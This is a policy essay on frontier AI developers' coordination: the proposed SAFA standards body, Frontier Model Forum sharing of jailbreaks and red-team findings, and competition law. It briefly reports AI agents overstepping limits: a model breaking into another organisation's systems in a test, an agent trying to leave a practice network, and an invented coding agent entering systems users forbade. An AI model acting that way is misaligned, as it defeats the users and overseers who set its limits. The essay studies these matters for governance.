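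The companies wanted the government to oversee the body, and the White House drafted an executive order. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had both publicly opposed new regulation, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

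By late September they had decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Chinese journalist 李 relayed further details from the same report in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support third-party tests before models are released, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. Accreditation could soon matter a good deal, because the companies that signed the White House accord, a voluntary pledge, all need an outside auditor.

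A working group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The leadership candidates included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but that nobody had yet approached some of the others.

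The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre. Both are well qualified but would have conflicts of interest to settle. METR is one of the evaluators that OpenAI has hired, and SAFA might have to decide whether to accredit it. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The field is so small that excluding everyone with such ties would make it hard to find experts, so a body like SAFA should at least publish the ties and keep people out of decisions about their own organisations.

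The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the government's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some members thought the centre lacked the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to supplement its work. Their concern was reasonable, since the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research.

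SAFA's founders could easily outspend the government centre, but money wouldn't get them the state secrets that some weapons tests need, or make testers paid by the industry look independent. However, the centre's staff now report informally to the White House, and some outsiders fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. A sensible division would let SAFA pay for test environments and routine checks, leave the weapons tests to the government, and have both publish their methods.

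The most important change since July is the loss of the government's role. Hassabis's plan would eventually have kept a model that failed its tests off the American market. Stan noted that nobody had specified SAFA's enforcement powers. Without such powers, a founder that disliked an audit could leave, lose only some goodwill and keep selling its models. SAFA could still be useful as a place to agree on incident reports, but as an enforcer it would resemble Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute.

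In early October, a report claimed that SAFA had formally launched. Neither the companies nor a major news organisation is known to have confirmed it, so SAFA is best treated as a plan. Its founders have gone back to asking for laws. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. If Congress passed something similar, SAFA might write the detailed standards, or the government might do so itself.

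### Whether founders will write rules their competitors can't meet

SAFA's working group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open-weight models out of the first round of assessments. These developers might still have to meet SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks SAFA would choose. SAFA had not settled who could become a member. A company could therefore be left out for a year and then have to follow rules written by three of its competitors.

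Gomez, of Cohere, objects to this more than to safety rules themselves. The Straits Times reported that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who will write them, who will have a say and whom they will protect. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a related complaint when he called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He said the large developers could absorb its fixed costs but companies with many small custom models couldn't.

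A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose an audit costs $10 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while one with $200 million would spend 5%. The smaller company might reasonably decide to stop building frontier models, even if its models are safe.

Hassabis's answer was to exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this sidesteps the accusation of regulatory capture. The exemption answers much of Sacks's complaint, because most small custom models would fall below the threshold. It helps Cohere, Mistral or an ambitious newcomer less, because they would reach the threshold just as they became serious competitors. SAFA would still have to say whether a small company that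 adapts a frontier open-weight model for hospitals needs its own audit or can rely on the original developer's.

The exemption also has a safety drawback. The Axios article notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Meta's absence from the first round is harder to defend on safety grounds, since one of its models also broke into another organisation's systems during a test. A body that assessed only its three founders would place no burden on their competitors, but it would miss some of the models that, by its own reasoning, it should check.

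Amodei's reply rests partly on Anthropic's record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that his support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, and said that Anthropic had tried to put prudence before profit. He later wrote that the company had several times given up revenue or part of its lead, and it recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. These sacrifices are some evidence of sincerity. But Karpf (2026), who doubts that the industry should police itself, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could therefore benefit the company even if Amodei is sincere.

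The rules themselves matter more than the motives behind them, and outsiders can judge the rules. A rule is more suspicious if it requires a particular method that only large companies use than if it requires a result. Requiring a red team of at least 50 people shuts out a small developer with good automated tests, whereas requiring a model to resist a specified set of attacks doesn't, provided that the developer can afford to run them.

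Some rules would be justified even though they hurt one kind of competitor. Suppose SAFA required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day. No maker of an open-weight model could comply, because it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. The founders could comply easily, because they sell most of their best models as online services. Yet a model that can't be withdrawn is more dangerous if something goes wrong. Whether the rule is fair depends on whether another rule, such as a longer period of testing before an open-weight release, would give similar protection with less harm to competitors. Founders have little reason to look for that alternative, so there is a good case for including someone else in the decision.

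Three features would make SAFA's rules easier for competitors to accept. Fees could rise with revenue, as SEMATECH's did, though preferably without a minimum fee that burdens small companies. Open-weight developers, customers and independent researchers could vote on the standards, and a company that failed an audit could appeal to someone outside the industry. Adding voters would slow SAFA's decisions, however, and some new members might join mainly to weaken the rules.

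Who should be admitted also depends on what the members will do together. A group that exchanges working jailbreaks should be small, because each additional recipient could leak them, while a group that writes rules for an industry should be much wider and has less excuse for secrecy. If SAFA does both, its founders could cite the danger of leaks as a reason to keep competitors out of the rule-writing as well. The founders would be more credible if they separated the two jobs, let any developer that meets published criteria help write the standards, and limited the exchange of dangerous findings to companies that could show they would keep the findings secure.

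## Writing the terms for sharing red-team findings

A developer that sends a rival a red-team finding can't control what the rival does with it, but the partners can rule out some uses in writing before they exchange anything. The main existing example is the agreement that every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

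### What the Forum's members share

The agreement is voluntary, applies only to members and covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks. Threat information covers attempts to break into or manipulate models and who might be responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. One investigation can produce all three. If a developer finds that a criminal group has used a jailbreak to get hacking advice from its model, the jailbreak is a vulnerability, the group is a threat, and the model's skill at hacking is a capability of concern.

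Members may use what they receive only for the nine "covered uses" listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026): detecting threats, making models safer, planning for incidents, designing safety tests, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring systems for misuse, and finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems. Most entries include an explicit limit, such as "for safety and security purposes only". The entry on safety research doesn't, and it may be the easiest to stretch, because a company could describe almost any study of how models behave as safety research.

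The Forum calls the scope "deliberately narrow". It argues that a short list of serious risks brings together the teams that work on them, gives those teams information they can act on, and makes companies more willing to keep taking part. But a narrow scope can leave gaps. For example, a badly set up practice network that lets agents reach the internet may not count as a vulnerability of the model, because the flaw is in the test equipment. A rival that uses the same contractor would still want to hear about it. Developers that write their own agreement could add flaws in test equipment as a fourth category.

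The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that a legitimate researcher or a criminal might ask. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

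Outsiders can't check these claims. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its text, and it hasn't disclosed how many findings members exchanged, which members supplied them, or whether a member that misuses a finding faces any penalty. The Forum could publish some of this without helping criminals. For example, publishing the number of findings each member sent would show if one company had supplied 90 of the last 100, without revealing any of the weaknesses.

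### Keeping sharing separate from incident reporting

In its May brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Companies share information continually, in several directions and mostly by choice, to prevent future harm. They report an incident after a specific event, usually because a law or order requires them to notify an authority. They respond to an incident by containing the damage and recovering from it. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, its developer responds by stopping the agent, reports the break-in to the authority, and shares information about the underlying weakness with rivals whose agents might do the same.

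The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Suppose a developer notices that an agent tried to leave a practice network but failed. This near miss falls below the reporting threshold, but the developer would like to warn a rival. If the law treated the warning as notice of an incident, the developer might have to file a report within days, before its engineers understood what had happened, and the report might lead to an investigation. A cautious lawyer would advise against sending the warning, so neither the rival nor the authority would learn of the near miss.

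The Frontier Model Forum has an interest here because its members pay for it and would have to file the reports. Companies could also use an exchange that was exempt from every reporting duty to discuss serious incidents out of public view. The simplest solution is to make the duty depend on what happened, not on whom the company told. A developer would then have to report a break-in whether or not it had warned a rival, and warning a rival about a near miss wouldn't make it reportable. The Forum keeps its own channel separate, and said in slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

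Even this rule wouldn't remove the legal risk of describing a weakness in writing, so some companies may prefer a phone call. The contract should still require a written record, because the recipient can't reliably fix a weakness from somebody's memory of a call.

### Sharing information about copied models

The Forum's members also share information that protects their sales. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about adversarial distillation, or copying a model through its outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times's version of the story. It isn't clear whether the 2025 agreement covers this exchange, though attempts to extract a model's abilities could count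 as threats.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* makes the safety argument that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. A developer can train its model to refuse questions about nerve gas, but somebody who copies the model's knowledge of chemistry may not bother to copy the refusals. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that Chinese companies have tried to copy leading American models into competing ones, some of which could have military uses.

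Developers have an equally clear commercial motive for stopping unauthorised distillation. US officials have estimated that it costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to the Hindustan Times. Even a copy with perfect safeguards would take customers from the original. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an attempt to extract the private reasoning that the company's models produce while working through a task. This reasoning can contain information withheld from the final answer and can help a competitor reproduce the model's abilities, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to stop the campaign.

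The safety benefit of stopping a copy depends on how much more dangerous it is than models anyone can already download. Stopping a copy that is no better at hacking than existing open-weight models mostly protects revenue. But if the copy would be the first downloadable model able to attack a power grid, stopping it could prevent a disaster even if the original developer lost no sales. The companies have not shown how much of the progress in Chinese models comes from distillation, so the size of either benefit is uncertain.

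Distillation is also an unusually easy subject for rivals to cooperate on, because the company that loses from the exchange is not a member. Even so, the companies limited what they shared because they were unsure what competition law allowed. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to reduce that uncertainty. Companies that exchange information about DeepSeek may still be unwilling to tell each other about weaknesses in their own models.

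### Why companies take more than they give

Companies have faced a similar problem with computer security since the 1990s, when the US government began encouraging industries to set up centres for exchanging information about attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each want to avoid a breach. Firm 1 chooses its security spending, x₁, to minimise its total expected cost:

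P(x₁, θ₂x₂)L + x₁

L is the loss from a breach and P is the probability of one. Firm 2 spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns, so θ₂x₂ is the part of its spending that helps firm 1. P falls as either firm's useful spending rises, but each extra dollar lowers it less than the last.

In the simplest version, shared knowledge is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. If each firm would spend 12 alone and firm 2 shares half of what it learns, firm 1 needs to spend only 12 − 0.5x₂ to get the same protection, where x₂ is firm 2's spending. The table shows the spending under three arrangements.

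| Arrangement | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 12 | 12 |
| Both share half | 8 | 8 |
| Only firm 2 shares half | 6 | 12 |

Both firms are equally well protected in every row. Sharing saves each of them 4, but firm 1 can save another 2 by keeping its knowledge to itself. Firm 2 then has to do all its own research, and firm 1 receives half of a larger amount. Firm 2 gets nothing back, so even a small cost of sharing, such as lawyers' fees, would make it stop too. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if the firms can choose how much to share, they will share nothing.

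Making the firms share would lower their costs but wouldn't necessarily make them safer. In another version of the model, a firm facing a loss of 100 cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when its partner shares. Its risk of a breach rises by about 4%, but the firm is better off because it saves more on security than its expected losses increase. A sharing agreement could save two developers money while making the public slightly less safe, which is another reason for them to promise to maintain their safety budgets.

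Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for its partner's losses and giving it a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then have good reason to prevent a breach at the other. But to set the right subsidy, the organisation running the exchange would need to know how likely each firm was to suffer a breach and how much it would lose, which nobody can estimate well for AI agents. Rewarding firms for useful findings, for example by lowering their Forum fees, is more practical.

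In their model, Gordon and colleagues assumed that a firm doesn't profit from its rival's breach, because they wanted to show that sharing can fail even without that motive to withhold information. AI developers might well profit from a rival's breach, so their close competition would probably make sharing even rarer.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) found in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* that competition can encourage firms to share security information. In their model, two competing firms decide how much to invest in security and how much to share before setting their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm if news of its weaknesses leaks and customers leave. But it also makes customers more confident in the rival that receives the information. The rival can then charge more, which lets the sharing firm raise its own prices too. Firms with more similar products gain more from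 this weaker price competition, so they share more.

Gal-Or and Ghose's result holds only if sharing increases customers' confidence. If customers respond to one firm's openness by avoiding the other, neither firm shares anything. The type of cost that sharing reduces also matters. A warning that saves a rival a single repair bill doesn't change its prices, but one that lets it run cheaper safety checks on every request lowers its cost per sale, so it can undercut the company that helped it. Gal-Or and Ghose found that these per-sale savings weaken the incentive to share.

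The models disagree partly because customers have no role in the first one. The more pessimistic model seems more accurate for AI developers at present, since customers can't reward a company for sharing findings if they don't know how many it has shared. This is another reason to publish totals. The evidence from computer security is old and thin, but it also suggests voluntary sharing is limited. In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48% of respondents said their companies notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified one of the industry centres.

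### The terms one by one

The Forum's public documents describe, at least in part, what members share, who receives it and how they may use it. They don't mention publication delays, credit, repairs, deletion, audits or exit. A developer negotiating with a single rival has to settle all nine of these terms.

The contract should set a minimum for what each red-team report contains, or partners will be tempted to leave out details. A useful minimum is the affected model versions, what the model does wrong, how often it does it, and enough detail to reproduce the problem. Sharing the sender's own fix should be optional, because the fix may reveal a training method, and a developer required to share its fixes might stop reporting the weaknesses.

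**Who may see it.** Each partner can name a few people who may open a full report and a larger group who may see only a summary. Sales staff need neither. If the partners use a go-between, they should limit its staff's access too. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in 2003 the security company NGSS broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's findings to third parties. A sender can discourage leaks by changing a few harmless details in each recipient's copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced.

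**Permitted uses.** The Forum's covered uses are a good starting point, but repairs can also improve products. Suppose a rival fixes an agent that ignores its instructions, and the agent then completes 5% more of its tasks. If the contract forbade any commercial gain, the rival might have to leave the weakness unfixed. A better contract would allow gains that come with a genuine repair and forbid projects whose main purpose is to improve the product. The contract should also forbid using a finding in advertising.

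**Delay before publication.** Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. AI developers could use the same period by default. They can often block a dangerous request within days, but changing how the model behaves may take much longer. A fixed deadline stops a slow partner from delaying publication indefinitely. One extension is reasonable if the partner explains what work remains, and the delay should end early if criminals are already using the weakness.

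Crediting the researchers who made a discovery by name gives them and their employer something in return for sharing it. If both companies found the weakness independently, they can use dated records to settle who deserves credit. They need not publish whose model failed more often, because that figure would be more useful for sales than for research.

No developer can promise to repair every reported weakness, so the terms can instead require each developer to confirm receipt within a day, assess the risk within a week and then tell its partner whether it will repair the weakness, restrict the model or accept the risk. A partner that keeps accepting serious risks without explanation is a poor choice for further sharing.

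Recipients of a red-team finding can delete the files, but they can't easily remove the finding from a model already trained on it or from their employees' memories. The contract should therefore require them to delete working examples after publication but let them keep their repairs. Developers may need those examples to check that the weakness hasn't returned in a later model, so a government institute or third-party evaluator could keep one copy.

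An outside auditor can check who opened a report, where the recipient stored it and whether product teams received it. It is much harder to find out whether the lessons improved a product, since the recipient can claim it had the same idea independently. Audits should cover sent reports as well as received ones, because a company that recorded 40 relevant findings internally and sent its partner two may be free-riding.

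A company that plans to leave the partnership has less reason to be honest in its final months. The contract can require 60 days' notice, let the other partner immediately stop sharing new findings, and keep the restrictions on findings already shared in force after the company leaves. It should also treat a sale to another developer as an exit, because otherwise the buyer could acquire the other partner's secrets along with the company.

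### A weakness in two companies' models

In this invented case, developers A and B belong to the Forum and have signed a contract on these terms. A discovers that its coding agent sometimes enters computer systems that users have told it not to enter.

| Day | What happens | Who has the full report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's testers find the weakness | Six people at A |
| 2 | A reproduces it in 18 of 20 trials on its own agent and 7 of 20 on B's public one | The same six |
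| 3 | A sends B a short warning, and B confirms receipt | The same six |
| 4 | A sends the full report | Six people at A and four at B |
| 6 | Both companies restrict the affected feature | The same ten |
| 9 | B learns from its logs that a customer's agent has already entered a supplier's system | The same ten |
| 14 | A warns the other four Forum members without naming B, and sends a government institute the full report | The ten, plus two people at the institute |
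| 40 | A's repair works in all 200 trials, but B's agent still fails in 6 of 200 | The same twelve |
| 75 | B's second repair works in all 200 trials | The same twelve |
| 93 | A and B publish a description of the weakness and their repairs, without a working example | The same twelve |
| 123 | A and B delete their working examples | The institute keeps one copy |

The contract needs to permit A's test of B's agent on day 2, because a developer's ordinary terms of service may forbid rivals from running such trials. A runs only 20 trials, enough to confirm that B's agent has the problem but too few to be much use for training a model.

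On day 9, B has a real incident as well as a shared weakness. It tells the customer and the supplier, stops the agent, and reports the break-in to the authority if the law requires it. Any duty to report comes from the break-in, so A's warning doesn't worsen B's legal position on reporting. B doesn't have to give A the customer's name or data, but it should tell A that the weakness has caused harm outside the laboratory, because that makes A's repair more urgent.

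The 90-day period begins with the warning on day 3 and ends on day 93. On day 40, A might want to publish, since its own agent is repaired and the announcement would make it look good. Waiting protects B's customers while B tries again to repair its own agent. If an outsider published the weakness on day 50, A and B would have to immediately tell their customers what to do, even though B's repair was unfinished.

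An imperfectly repaired agent could still pass all 200 trials. If it failed in 1.5% of trials, for example, it would have about a 5% chance of doing so. A and B should therefore keep monitoring the agents after day 75 and share any new failures.

The hardest decision is what to tell developer C, and when. C makes an open-weight agent and doesn't belong to the Forum. If A leaves C out until day 93, C's users remain exposed for three months. If A sends C the full report on day 14, C can repair its next version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and one more company has a working example that could leak. A could instead ask the institute to test C's agent and give C only the result and repair advice. C could then warn its users before A and B publish, and nobody at C would need to see the working example.

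## Staying within competition law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, lets rivals cooperate on a great deal, but it has no general exception for agreements with a good purpose. In the invented case of the shared weakness, developers A and B told each other only about a fault and its repair. If B had added that its next agent would launch in March, and A had promised to delay its own until April, the conversation might have been a crime.

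### How a safety agreement can break the law

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil cases under it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. States and injured customers or companies can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win normally receive three times their losses.

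Agreements on output, price or release dates carry the most legal risk. Two developers that agree to release one model a year each, or to add the same "safety fee" to their prices, have stopped competing on something customers care about. An agreement can also be unlawful because it excludes competitors, for instance if three developers persuade hospitals to buy only certified models and then refuse to certify a fourth company's. Rivals can also break the law just by exchanging commercially sensitive information. A developer that learns its rival's next model is six months late can keep its own prices high, even without an agreement.

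American courts condemn some agreements under the "per se" rule, without asking whether they did any harm or had a good justification. Price-fixing is the standard example, and competitors that agree to limit output usually get the same treatment. Courts judge most other agreements, including most joint research, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have worked just as well.

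Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court reviewed an ethics code that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument, because companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Only Congress can decide that. Developers that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

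### Four activities, from safest to riskiest

The ratings in this table are rough, and details can move an activity up or down.

| Activity | Legal risk | Main reason | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging weaknesses | Low | Technical facts help each company repair its own model | Adding launch dates, prices or customers' names |
| Building common tests | Low to moderate | Joint research saves money and leaves each company free to compete | Banning members from building their own tests, or denying competitors a test they need |
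| Agreeing a minimum standard | Moderate | A standard can improve products, but it can also exclude competitors | Making it compulsory, or letting a few companies write it to suit their own models |
| Agreeing to slow development | High | Competitors limit output or innovation | Setting common dates or limits without government involvement |

The first row has official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that exchanges between AI developers about specific weaknesses, malicious uses, incidents or defences are similar. The comparison is weaker for talks about capabilities, training budgets or release timing, which are closer to the strategic plans that the 2014 statement didn't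 cover. A red-team report can include both kinds of information. If a developer reports a flaw in an unreleased model "before the March launch", it should delete the launch date.

Shared tests raise more competition concerns as customers start to rely on them. Two developers do little harm by keeping an experimental test to themselves. But if every bank requires a score on that test, a competitor that can't take it can't sell to banks. The test's owners would then have good reason to let the competitor take it for a fair fee.

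*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can abuse a safety standard. An American fire-safety association was voting on whether to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires in tall buildings. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. A jury found the leading steel company liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The steel makers had packed the meeting to protect their sales, though they could also cite real worries about burning plastic. SAFA's critics fear something similar, but SAFA's founders could control a vote without recruiting anyone if they were the only voters.

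A minimum standard is easier to defend if companies are free to ignore or exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The three companies had used ordinary technical meetings to settle, among other things, the size of the tank for the cleaning fluid. Two AI developers would set a minimum standard by agreeing to run at least 1,000 tests before each launch. If they also agreed to run no more than 1,000, so that neither could advertise a safer model, they would be limiting competition as the carmakers did.

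The fourth activity, a slowdown, is the riskiest because it limits innovation directly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that plaintiffs can describe such commitments as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. The carmakers were accused of holding back something that protected the public, whereas AI developers would say they were holding back something dangerous. That difference matters morally, but either way competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

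The developers could still argue that the per se rule shouldn't apply, because courts usually reserve it for practices they know well, and no American court has ruled on an agreement to slow AI. A narrow agreement, such as one not to launch a model that has failed a test for escaping its network, also looks more like a quality standard than a limit on output. But even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to show a benefit to competition, and reducing deaths in a disaster doesn't obviously count as one.

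A developer can avoid most of the competition-law risk by making its own release decisions. Anthropic can delay a model for three months, and OpenAI can read about it and do the same, provided they haven't agreed to. They could also jointly design a test, with each free to launch regardless of the result. These approaches protect them less against a reckless rival than a binding pause would, so some developers want the law changed.

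### What American law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the most useful American statute for a joint testing project. Congress passed it in 1984 for research and extended it to joint production in 1993. It covers experiments, the development and testing of engineering techniques, and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge joint ventures covered by the Act under the rule of reason. The Act defines "joint venture" broadly enough to include a contract, so developers don't need to create a new company.

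The partners can also limit the damages they might owe if, within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what the project is for. The government then publishes a notice. If a plaintiff later proves that the notified project broke the law and cost it $50 million, the partners owe $50 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of $150 million plus legal costs. A court can still order them to stop. The limit applies only to conduct that the notification covers, so partners that add a new activity should file again.

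These protections don't cover an agreement to slow development. The Act excludes most agreements on how members market their other products. It also excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect a partner's secrets. Two developers could notify the government of a joint project to test agents, but the Act wouldn't protect a clause that stopped both from training larger models. This is the main reason to accept Holland & Knight's view that the Act only partly protects pacing agreements.

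The Act also limits damages against standards organisations that are open, balance different interests, decide by consensus and allow appeals. A body like SAFA could seek this protection if it met those conditions, but the limit would not cover the companies that take part in it.

Developers used to have more detailed advice. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines for collaborations among competitors, with two "safety zones" in which they would normally leave a collaboration alone. The first covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. Research collaborations could also qualify under the second, if at least three other independent efforts could compete with them. The leading American developers might well have exceeded the 20% limit, but a joint safety project could have qualified under the second zone, given how many companies build large models.

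The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024. The FTC voted three to two to withdraw them, and Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, voted against. The agencies don't appear to have published a replacement, so developers have to rely on court decisions, statutes and advice on individual projects.

A developer can ask the Justice Department for a "business review" letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed project. The FTC gives similar opinions. In July 2020 the department told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it didn't intend to challenge their plan to share information about factory capacity for Covid antibody treatments. The companies had promised not to exchange prices. Such a letter could help two developers with an unusual project, but it doesn't bind courts or stop customers from suing.

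An exemption in a statute is stronger. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. A jailbreak that criminals are using to break into computers could plausibly qualify. A model's knowledge of how to grow a virus probably wouldn't, because it isn't a threat to a computer system. The Act explicitly doesn't permit price-fixing or exchanges of information about future competitive plans.

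The Act that provides this exemption lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it, but only until 30 September 2026. A company that wants to rely on the exemption for a new exchange after that date needs to confirm that Congress has renewed the Act. If Congress hasn't, the exemption still protects exchanges made while it was in force. The 2014 policy statement is separate from the Act and has no expiry date.

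### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose purpose or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. This defence gives companies more room to make arguments about quality than American law does, though an agreement to slow research would be harder to defend on the ground that it promotes technical progress.

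The EU exempts many research agreements in advance. Under a regulation that took effect in July 2023, competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign. Suppose that, in Europe, OpenAI had 40% of a market, Google 20%, Mistral 6% and Cohere 3%. Mistral and Cohere could use the exemption together because their combined share would be 9%, but OpenAI and Google couldn't, because theirs would be 60%. The shares would be quite different for coding agents than for chatbots, and deciding which market to measure is one of the harder parts of the test.

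An agreement between partners with a combined market share above 25% may still be legal, but the partners have to assess it under Article 101 themselves. Below 25%, they still need to give each other full access to the final results, and they lose the exemption if they fix prices, limit output or forbid each other to do unrelated research. Even partners with a small market share therefore can't use the regulation to agree on a general slowdown.

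The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on "horizontal" cooperation, meaning cooperation between competitors, cover information exchange and standards as well as joint research. They treat an exchange of future prices or production plans as especially serious. They are more permissive about standards if anyone in the market can help set them, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is available on fair terms. A test for runaway agents could meet these conditions if it were voluntary, but would need a fuller defence if it were compulsory.

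*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines proposals for cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU law. One is OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building AI more capable than people at most work. Keeping this promise would remove a competitor from the market, which joint safety research would not do. Hua and Belfield found that several proposals could conflict with competition law, but thought that companies could reduce the conflict through careful design. The paper predates the 2023 rules, so a developer can use it to spot problems but would need to check the current thresholds separately.

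### The argument over a waiver

Developers were already worried about antitrust before September 2026. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was monitoring cooperation between AI companies. He declined to say whether the exchange about Chinese copying was a problem. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considered whether antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested.

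In his 12 September essay, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress, and conceded that some of this was "legally challenging". He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A waiver limited to conversations would let rivals discuss a slowdown, but not necessarily agree on one. Amodei also thought regulation would work better than voluntary agreements, because it would bind companies that refused to cooperate.

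Three days later Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that he was discussing OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, which he compared to airlines helping each other prevent accidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a slowdown. Lehane and Amodei could therefore both be right, because developers don't need a waiver to warn each other about a jailbreak but probably do need legal protection before they promise to train more slowly.

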